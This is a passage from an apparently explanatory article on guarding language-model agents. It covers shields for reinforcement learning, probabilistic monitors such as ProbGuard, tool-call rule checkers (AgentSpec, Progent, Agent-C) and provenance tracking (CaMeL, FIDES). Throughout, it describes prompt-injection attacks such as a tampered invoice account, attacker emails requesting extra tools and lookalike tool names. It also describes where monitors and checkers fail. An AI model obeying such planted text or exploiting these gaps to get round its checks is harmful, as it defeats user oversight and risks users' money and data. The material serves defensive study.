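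The developer could also make the model allow for a wider range of conditions from the start. Allowing for an inflow of 3 litres a second lowers the limit for opening the valve from 93 to 90 litres. Each such allowance restricts the agent further, and with enough of them no winning region remains. If nobody knows the right limits, a program can learn a model from experience, as in Xiao and colleagues' work and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

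A shield with a correct model can still fail if its observations are wrong. If the level sensor sticks at 50 litres, the shield will let the agent open the valve on a full tank. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but can't ensure that the drone's vision software recognises an object in front of it.

### What a language-model agent lacks

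The construction needs a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a complete account of what may follow each action. Nobody has these for an office assistant with open-ended tools. The assistant can write any email and, if it can run commands, any program. The effects depend on people, websites and other software. The shield also can't observe everything that matters. In Gray Swan's build-cache scenario, a request to delete a file would not have revealed that another team was using the file.

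Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, object to game-based shields even for ordinary reinforcement learning, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions and somebody has to build and test the model. They propose that a person specify unsafe actions directly, and that the learner generalise from an incomplete list. This is much less work and closer to what developers of language-model agents do. But for the water tank, somebody would have to work out the 93-litre limit by hand, and in a more complicated system people will overlook some of these limits.

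A few of the assistant's rules are simple enough for a shield. For the transfer cap, it only has to add one term to the ordinary check: *r*, the scheduled payments to the plumber still due today. With *s* already sent, *v* proposed and a cap of *c*, the shield permits the transfer only when

*s* + *v* + *r* ≤ *c*

With a cap of $500 and a $100 payment due at noon, this gives the morning limit of $400. It relies on a model in which the bank makes each scheduled payment and no other money leaves the account except through the transfer tool. A developer could check both assumptions.

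An assistant also needs less foresight than a car because it can usually wait without making anything worse. Blocking the violating tool call itself is therefore often early enough. Looking ahead matters when something else continues while the assistant waits, like the standing order, or when the assistant can reach a state where its rules conflict.

Suppose the assistant must confirm each payment by email within its next ten actions, and must send nothing once the user revokes access. It pays the plumber, but the user revokes access before it sends the confirmation. The assistant will now break a rule if it sends the email or if it reaches the ten-action limit without sending it. A monitor that checks one action at a time would have allowed the payment, and can now prevent a violation only by stopping the assistant from doing anything more. If the assistant must always be able to continue,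 a shield designed for the worst case will forbid every payment, because the user could always revoke access before the confirmation is sent. Such a shield would be useless in practice, but computing it would reveal the conflict before any money moved. The developer could then exempt confirmations from the revocation rule, or combine payment and confirmation in one tool.

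## Shields when some risk has to be accepted

A shield designed for the worst case forbids every payment if the user might revoke access before the assistant can confirm it. Suppose such a revocation happens once in 10,000 payments. Most people would accept that risk for one payment, but perhaps not for an unlimited number. If they want to keep the chance of at least one such revocation below 1%, the assistant can make 100 payments (0.995%) but not 101.

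Machines that move around often have to accept some risk. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that optimized only for reward had a 12.5% chance of ending up in the pit. A shield that allowed no risk blocked 98% of the agent's actions.

### Putting a number on risk

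A *Markov decision process* is an environment model with probabilities. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The water-tank model lists the levels the tank might reach in the next second. A Markov decision process would also give the probability of each level.

The probability of eventually reaching a bad state depends on what the agent does later. Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest probability that any policy can achieve from state *s*. The risk of taking action *a* in *s* is then

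risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s*′. This is the probability of harm if the agent takes action *a* now and acts as safely as possible from then on. A shield that tolerates no risk permits only actions whose risk is zero.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a threshold shield, which judges an action against the safest alternative. The developer chooses a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield permits action *a* when

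δ · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in *s*

The shield permits only the safest actions when δ is 1 and every action when δ is 0. When δ is 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so if the safest action has a 1% risk, anything up to 2% is allowed. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one permitted action, even in a state where every action is dangerous, whereas a fixed cap of 2% might block them all.

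The threshold shield stops being useful when a risk-free action exists, because its limit, twice the lowest risk, is then zero. All of Heck and colleagues' test environments had such an action, so they also tried a version that permits any action whose risk is within a fixed amount of the lowest.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger, cut the largest model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They had the shield calculate risk only ten steps ahead because, over an unlimited game, the ghosts will often catch the player whatever it does, so every action would look equally bad.

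| Maze | Ghosts | Training games won, no shield | Training games won, shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

Three or four ghosts can surround the player even when the shield looks ten steps ahead. The shield still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, most of the danger was in a few places, so the rest of the warehouse hardly needed a shield. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

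### How acceptable risks add up

The threshold shield does not keep the total risk below any particular limit. Suppose a robot has to make a final crossing with an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. On the way there, it twice chooses between a safe detour and a shortcut that adds a 10% risk of its own. (These numbers are from an example by Heck and colleagues.) The owner sets a limit of 20% for the whole trip.

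| Choices | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One shortcut | 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 27.1% |

With δ at 0.5, the shield permits the first shortcut because 19% is less than twice 10%. If the robot gets through, the shield makes the same comparison at the second shortcut and permits that one too. Each decision looks reasonable, but the whole trip has a 27.1% risk.

The risk formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after each choice, so, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, a series of bad choices can make breaking the rule very likely. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but a shield that caps risk at a fixed level under that assumption can be too restrictive or leave the agent with no permitted action.

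A shield could keep to the 20% limit by always forbidding the same one of the two shortcuts. To let the robot take either, the shield has to remember whether the robot took the first one. The daily transfer cap also requires memory, but of money transferred rather than risk taken.

### Why a shield can't keep the limit and leave every safe policy alone

The water-tank shield never lets the agent break the rule and never blocks an action unnecessarily. Heck and colleagues prove that this combination isn't generally possible once the rule allows some risk. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state Markov decision process in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe policy untouched.

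In essence, the example for a 50% risk limit has a fair coin send the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster.

| Door in the left room | Door in the right room | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 50% |
| Safe | Dangerous | 50% |
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 100% |

Only the last policy exceeds the limit. Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the dangerous door. Blocking it interferes with an agent that would have chosen the safe door on the right, whose policy is within the limit. If the shield permits the left door, it has to block the dangerous door on the right, or some agent will use both. That interferes with an agent that chooses the safe door on the left and the dangerous one on the right, which is also within the limit.

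More memory or computing power wouldn't help, because the agent enters only one room per run, and the run contains no evidence of what it would have done in the other. A probability limit applies to all the runs an agent might have, so like the rule about leaking medical appointments through a calendar, it can't be judged from a single trace.

The theorem applies to shields that must work for any agent. A developer who had the agent's complete policy could calculate its risk beforehand without guessing about the other room. That is feasible for a small program, but nobody can list what a language model would do in every situation.

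### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose several ways to accept some risk. Their *optimistic* shield assumes the agent makes the safest choice everywhere outside the current run. It starts with a budget equal to the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk. Each choice uses up budget according to how much riskier it is than the safest one and how likely the agent was to reach that point.

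For the robot, the budget is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9 points of risk. The second would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, since the robot has only a 90% chance of reaching it, and the total of 17.1 is over budget. The shield blocks the second shortcut, so the trip's risk stays at 19%. In the two rooms, the budget is 50 points and either dangerous door adds exactly 50. The shield permits both, and disaster is certain for an agent that chooses both. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee that risk stays within the limit.

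The *pessimistic* shield treats the agent as though it would make the worst choice everywhere else, so it permits risky actions only after safer choices have lowered the worst case enough. The robot's worst case starts at 27.1% and must fall by 7.1 points before the shield permits anything risky. It hasn't fallen at all by the first shortcut, so the shield sends the robot on the detour. The detour lowers the worst case by 8.1 points to 19%, and the shield then permits the second shortcut. In the two rooms, the pessimistic shield blocks both dangerous doors. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks many agents that would have stayed within the limit anyway.

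A *saturated* shield keeps risk within the limit and can't permit any more policies without exceeding it. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits the dangerous door in the left room but never in the right, and another does the reverse. Both are equally safe, so the developer has to decide which harmless agents to obstruct.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for finding one, so they work toward one step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's proposed choices. For each choice, a program calculates the worst that any agent could do if the shield permitted that choice, and adds the permission only if the worst case stays within the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later.

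The shield can also come to permit more actions while the agent is in use, as long as it changes only between runs. Suppose instead that it could change during a run, and that it starts out permitting neither dangerous door. It could add the left door during a run through the left room, or the right door during a run through the right room, and either addition alone would keep it within the limit. But an agent that wanted the dangerous door would then get it whichever way the coin fell.

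### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in the pit grid, two drone-delivery tasks and a battery-management problem. For each, they used a greedy agent, a timid one and one that acted at random, with three different limits. These are the results for the greedy agent on the drone tasks, with a limit of 20%:

| Shield | Smaller task: probability of harm | Smaller task: actions allowed | Larger task: probability of harm | Larger task: actions allowed |
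|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% |
| No risk tolerated | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Threshold, fixed amount | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
| Built between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

In nearly every test, the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than one that tolerates no risk. The shields built step by step performed best among those with a guarantee. On the larger task, the threshold shield allowed more actions than either of them and was also safer, but nobody can tell in advance when this will happen. On the smaller task it blocked nothing, and in the battery problem it left the greedy agent with a 47.9% probability of failure when the limit was 1%.

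Using history also helped on the larger drone task, where a version of the shield that ignored it allowed only 16.0% of actions. In the battery problem, however, that version did slightly better than the one with memory.

The step-by-step method is practical for models with up to 87,000 states. The shields answered at least 700 queries a second, and most reached nearly their full permissiveness after 40,000 steps of experience. But the guarantee holds only if the developer has the correct probabilities for the whole model.

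### Computing risk during operation, and with imperfect sensors

Calculating the risk in every state in advance wastes computation if the agent will visit few of them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that does the calculation between decisions instead. While a robot drives down a corridor, a program works out which situations it could face at the next junction, including where the other robots might be by then. For each available turn, the program calculates the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the turns that are too risky compared with the safest one. In the paper's Snake experiments, every agent won more games with a shield than without one.

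The calculation has no guaranteed finishing time, so the method suits only agents that can wait. It can also lead an agent into a situation where every option is bad, if the danger lies beyond the last step it examined. An office assistant can usually wait, but it rarely has the model of its environment that the method needs.

These methods also assume that the shield receives the true state. When sensors are imprecise, a cautious shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. If the water tank's sensor may be off by 2 litres, the shield must stop the valve from opening at any reading above 91, because the true level might be above 93. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines the agent's policy with the noisy readings to produce a safer policy, instead of simply sorting actions into safe and unsafe.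 This is less certain to prevent unsafe actions than a hard block, but it lets the agent act when no action is certain to be safe.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

Nobody has a Markov decision process for an assistant with open-ended tools. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate a simpler model from recordings of the agent at work. (Earlier versions of the system went by the name Pro2Guard.) Their running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

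1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state.
2. The developer records the agent doing the task many times and converts each recording into a sequence of these states.
3. A program counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%.
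4. From these frequencies, the program calculates the probability that a run will stay safe from each state onwards.
5. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the monitor would respond if the robot was about to leave a lit stove and the model's estimated probability of staying safe was 86%. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. Looking up a stored probability takes less than 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with a language model's response time.

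The resulting model is a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no actions to choose between. It describes what this agent usually does, whereas a shield's model describes what could happen if the agent acted differently. If the developer switches to a new language model, the old recordings may no longer apply. According to Dantas and colleagues, a related system, AgentGuard, learns a Markov decision process of the agent's behaviour during operation, which might handle such changes better.

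### Where the 65% reduction comes from

Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring "reduced unsafe actions by 65.37 %" in one study of household agents. The study is ProbGuard. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues ran an agent based on gpt-4o-mini in a household simulator, with 30 recordings for each task to build the model:

| Response to predicted danger | Safety threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
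|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The 65.37% is the relative fall from 40.63% to 14.07% in the last row. The monitor in that row added a warning to the prompt without blocking any actions and left the next action to the model, so the figure measures how well an instruction works when a monitor triggers it. The figure also seems to be based on runs rather than actions, since the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100% when there is no monitor.

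The warning did better on both measures than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5, which is good evidence that well-timed instructions help. Getting the unsafe share much lower required stopping the agent, and at a threshold of 0.9 this cut completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. If the runs completed without a monitor were safe, as the totals suggest, the monitor prevented about four in five of them from finishing.

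Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, whose software isn't a language model. In this test they measured false alarms directly. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives and gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning before a violation, though in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than one second. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, with a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

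Thirty recordings per task are far too few to guarantee accurate estimates. By the calculation in *ProbGuard*, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings each to put the estimated probability within 10 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Rare violations are the hardest to estimate. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 recordings will contain no violation. The program allows for this by adding one imaginary occurrence of every possible transition. A transition that never happened in 30 visits to a state with three possible successors then gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. This keeps the monitor from treating unseen dangers as impossible, but it can also cause false alarms.

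The method also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. This is doubtful for language models, since GPT-5.5 finished tasks unsafely far more often when the user hadn't just restated the safety rule. Unless one of the expert's questions covers whether the rule was just restated, the monitor will assign the same probability in both cases.

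## Rule checkers for tool calls

A rule checker applies explicit rules to each tool call the model proposes, and it always gives the same answer for the same call and history. It doesn't need the model of the environment that a shield requires or the recordings of the agent at work that ProbGuard requires. The simplest checkers look only at the call itself. Richer ones also use earlier calls or track where the values in the call came from.

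### Rules about a single call

A user who asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob may mean her son, but another Bob may have joined her company last week. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, use this example to introduce a small language for rules. A rule names a trigger, which is the event that makes the checker consult it, then one or more conditions, then a response. For the assistant that pays the plumber, a rule might read:

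```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger transfer
check !is_known_payee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the model proposes a transfer, the checker looks up whether the user has approved the recipient before. If not, it asks the user. Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, run an action the developer has prepared, or tell the model which rule it broke and let it plan again.

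Each condition is an ordinary Python function, so most of the work is writing functions like `is_known_payee`. These functions can also read the history, so a developer could write one that adds up the day's transfers and enforces the 500-dollar cap. However, the language doesn't help ensure that the sum is right.

Wang and colleagues tried hand-written rules on a coding agent. They used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 30 risky instructions for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote one rule per kind. Their headline result is that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. The counts behind it are more complicated:

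| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to run code | 422 |
| The code lacked the flaw that the instruction asked for | 58 |
| A rule flagged the code | 333 |
| No rule flagged the code | 31 |

Leaving out the 58 programs without the flaw, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. A flag sent the program to a person for inspection rather than blocking it automatically. The researchers played that person and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless, so the rules and the inspection together stopped 275 programs. That is about 90% of the harmful programs if all 31 unflagged ones were harmful. Of the 31 misses, 22 involved side channels, a kind of flaw through which a program can leak a secret indirectly, for example by how long it takes to run.

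Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent using only instructions that were meant to be risky, and about one flag in six was a false alarm. They didn't give the agent ordinary work, so the trial doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt a programmer who intended nothing risky.

Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. It permits pouring only onto objects on a list, such as houseplants, so it also blocks pouring onto harmless objects that aren't on the list.

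In a third trial, a simulated self-driving car obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios. It used rules that an earlier project had written for the same scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average for the coding agent and the robot, whose tasks lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

### Listing what the task needs

AgentSpec allows any call that no rule objects to. Progent works the other way round. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, list the calls that the current task needs and block the rest. For the plumber's invoice, the list could be:

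- allow `transfer` when the recipient is the plumber's saved account and the amount is at most 180
- allow `send_email` when the recipient is the plumber's saved address

The conditions can compare numbers, match text patterns and combine other conditions, but they can check only the arguments of the proposed call. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns the reason to the model so the model can try something else. An organisation can add permanent rules, including prohibitions, that no task-specific list can override.

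A list of allowed tools this narrow suits only one task, so a language model writes a new one from each user's request. The model also revises the list as the agent learns more. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the agent may need tools that nobody could have named beforehand. But an attacker can exploit these revisions by sending an email that requests more tools.

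Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new lists. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A revised policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. Any other revision counts as an expansion. To tell them apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* forbids. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the revision automatically, and otherwise it requires approval. Lowering the plumber's limit from 180 to 150 dollars is a narrowing. Adding a second bank account is an expansion, even if a line in the invoice has fooled the model that writes the policy.

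To enforce the daily cap, the model could lower the plumber's limit from 500 dollars to 300 after a transfer of 200, and Progent would accept the change. The solver would also accept a limit of 400, because it checks only that the new policy is no wider than the old one, not that the subtraction is correct. Restoring the limit to 500 dollars the next morning would need approval, because that would widen the policy.

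Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. They used gpt-4o both as the agent and to write the policies.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no revisions | 2.5% |
| Revisions, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
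| Revisions, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks better, cutting the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in the runs that produced the headline figures of 1.0% and 3.9%, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore contributed nothing to those figures, which mostly measure how well gpt-4o writes narrow policies. Using the guarantee may take little effort, since only 6% of revisions were expansions. But the person who reviewed them in the test was probably more attentive than the average user would be after a month of requests.

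Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task. If the user asks for a good kettle under 50 dollars, text on a web page can still lead the agent to buy the attacker's kettle. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes in its replies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes more generally that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies. Some attacks that got through on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too, because their writers knew which tools to trust.

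### Rules about the order of calls

A rule like the ban on sending anything after the user revokes access depends on earlier events in the run. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has five operators for rules of this kind. Here *f* and *g* are tools, and *c* and *d* are conditions on their arguments:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(*f*, *c*) | Every call to *f* satisfies *c* |
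| Exists(*f*, *c*) | At least one call to *f* satisfies *c* |
| Before(*f*, *c*, *g*, *d*) | Whenever a call to *f* satisfies *c*, an earlier call to *g* satisfied *d* |
| After(*f*, *c*, *g*, *d*) | Whenever a call to *f* satisfies *c*, a later call to *g* satisfies *d* |
| Seq(*f*, *c*, *g*, *d*) | A call to *f* satisfying *c* happens, and then a call to *g* satisfying *d* |

A developer can join these with "and", "or" and "not". The revocation rule becomes

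not Seq(`revoke_access`, True, `send_email`, True)

where "True" means that any arguments count. Because the user revokes access and the model doesn't, the harness has to enter the revocation in the history as though it were a tool call.

None of the operators adds up amounts, so they can't enforce the daily cap on their own. Agent-C also lets a rule look up facts through read-only functions that the tool's developer supplies. For the cap, one of these functions could return the total sent to a recipient today.

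When the model proposes a call, Agent-C goes through these steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments and checks that each argument is of the right type.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need.
3. It translates the rules, the history and the proposed call into logical formulas, and asks a solver whether any way of continuing the run would satisfy them all.
4. If the answer is yes, the harness runs the call. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures it returns an error message to the model.

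Step 3 tests for a bad prefix, a beginning that violates the rules however the agent continues. Suppose a customer asks about an order and the model immediately proposes `get_order_details`. The rule requires an earlier call that identified the customer, so no later call can satisfy it. The solver therefore finds no solution, and the model has to try again, ideally by asking the customer for an email address.

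To retry a tool call with an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the tool's name and lower the probability that the model writes the same call again. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call from those models. Kamath and colleagues found that, on retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, backing up raised task success from 36.5% to 42.1% and cut the text the model generated by about 40%.

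The confirmation rule, which requires the assistant to email the payee after each transfer, can be written with the After operator. But the solver never blocks a transfer under this rule, because the assistant could always send the email later. Agent-C checks the rule again when the model tries to finish, and if a confirmation is still missing, it ends the run with an error. By then, the money has already been sent. Ray's theorem describes the same limit, and Agent-C's guarantee accounts for it. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never allows a call that makes compliance impossible, and that every run that ends without an error obeys all the rules.

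### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. They added 34 adversarial tasks of their own, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a stranger's order. These are the results for the two commercial models:

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules alone | Followed the rules with Agent-C | Task success alone | Task success with Agent-C |
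|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adversarial retail | 23.5% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-5, adversarial retail | 70.6% | 100% | – | – |

The overall compliance figures of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 average over all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. They make the models look less reliable than they were with ordinary shoppers, and more reliable than they were with ordinary airline passengers. The conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues puts overall task success at 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at 61.0% and 64.3% for GPT-5. (Another version of the abstract has higher success figures, which don't fit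 the paper's own tables.)

Agent-C raised the average compliance of three open-weight Qwen3 models from 37.8% to 100%. The same models reached 82.3% with AgentSpec and 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. The largest of the three completed 53.3% of retail tasks with Agent-C, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 25.5% with no checker. It completed 38.7% of airline tasks with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. Agent-C also made ordinary tasks take 44% longer for this model.

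### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues had already proved that Agent-C enforces its rules, so a compliance score below 100% would have pointed to a bug. Agent-C's perfect score is useful evidence that the software works as proved, but not that the rules were right.

The researchers themselves translated the shop's and the airline's written policies into rules for the benchmark on which they tested the system. If the translation lost part of a sentence's meaning, an agent could break the written policy while complying with every rule. Some sentences also concern things that a checker can't observe directly. The policy requires the customer's explicit approval for certain actions, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that only records that the customer agreed. The model calls this tool, so if it misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, the checker will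 find the approval in the history and allow the action.

The harm figures are a more independent test, because the researchers listed by hand which sequences of calls would count as harmful in each adversarial task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks without Agent-C. No model did so in any of the 34 adversarial tasks when Agent-C was used. That is encouraging, but with only 34 tasks, a true rate of up to about 8% would be consistent with seeing no harm, even if the tasks were a random sample of such requests.

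Task success rose partly because of how it was defined. A task counted as a success only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule, so eliminating violations could raise the score without the agent finishing any more tasks. Still, if blocking calls had often left the agent stuck, success would have fallen, and on these tasks it didn't.

### Rules about where data came from

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The assistant proposes transferring 180 dollars to that account. The amount is under the cap, the user hasn't revoked anything, and the call history breaks no rules. This call differs from a proper one because the account number came from an email, not from the user's saved contacts.

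Security engineers have tracked the origin of data since the 1970s, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent agent defences in that tradition. These defences attach labels to data, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds, one for whether data is trusted and one for whether it is secret. When a program combines values, the result takes the more restrictive label, so a sentence containing a trusted name and an untrusted account number is untrusted.

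A language model makes this difficult because everything in its context can influence everything it writes. Once the model has read one untrusted email, a strict system has to treat all its later output as untrusted. Google DeepMind's CaMeL avoids this by using two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program for the whole task. For the invoice, the program might be:

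```
invoice = find_email("plumber invoice")
amount = extract(invoice, "amount due")
transfer(saved_account("plumber"), amount)
send_email(saved_address("plumber"), "Payment sent")
```

The `extract` step calls a second model, which reads the invoice but can't use any tools. It returns a value, and software called an interpreter stores that value with labels recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the developer's rules on the call and its labels.

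If the invoice contains an instruction to send another 300 dollars to a second account, no second transfer happens, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the invoice. The model therefore never has to decide which instructions in the invoice to ignore.

An attacker can still change the values. If the invoice says 480 dollars, the second model will report 480. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for this:

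always: `send_money` is called ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

where "tainted" means that the value depends on an untrusted source. The rule stops the inflated payment, but it also stops the honest one, because in this program the amount always comes from an email. The developer could apply the rule only to the recipient and leave the amount to the daily cap, or have the user approve any amount that comes from an email. If the user had typed "180 dollars" in the request, the payment would pass.

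Labels also offer another way to enforce the assistant's rule about personal data. Suppose the user marks a staff-absence file as readable only by two managers. Anything the assistant derives from the file carries the same restriction, and the interpreter blocks any email that would send it to someone else. Nobody has to judge whether "out again this week" is personal data. But the check also blocks emails that use only a harmless fact from the file, such as the number of employees, and it doesn't protect personal data in files that nobody marked.

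### How well tracking works

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as other agents. Shi and colleagues, however, note that CaMeL reduces task success and requires developers to rebuild the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which also labels data but has a more flexible planner that hides selected information from the model. The paper reports a modest loss of task success on AgentDojo compared with unprotected agents.

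Some loss is hard to avoid when the planner has to write the program before anything reads the data. A request like "do what Alice's email asks" gives the planner almost no information to plan with. Progent can handle that request by adding tools during the task, but someone has to be asked to approve them.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen. The planning model writes a program with branches for what the screen might show, and a second model reads the screenshots. A verifier checks the second model's reports and ends the task if it detects an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL for using a restricted form of Python for its programs, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

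Labels can also miss influence that doesn't involve copying a value. If a program pays an invoice today because it is overdue, a false due date can trigger the payment without supplying any part of it. An agent may also store something it read and act on it days later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches records of finished runs for such influence. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false connections. The same researchers built NeuroTaint and the benchmark, which favours their system. NeuroTaint works only after a run, so it can reveal an attack but not stop it.

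CaMeL's own rules each apply to a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues add rules about the whole task and check them against the planning model's program before any of it runs. Their software turns the program into a state machine, and a model checker examines every path through it for one that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the planning model receives a description of the path and writes a new program. Because a loop can run any number of times, the state machine allows for every possible count, and the checker sometimes rejects a program that would have been safe.

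Having the whole program makes the confirmation rule much easier to handle, because the checker can verify that every path containing a transfer goes on to send a confirmation email. The email may still fail, for example if the mail server is down, but a program that omits it will not pass the check.

### Harmful calls that look ordinary

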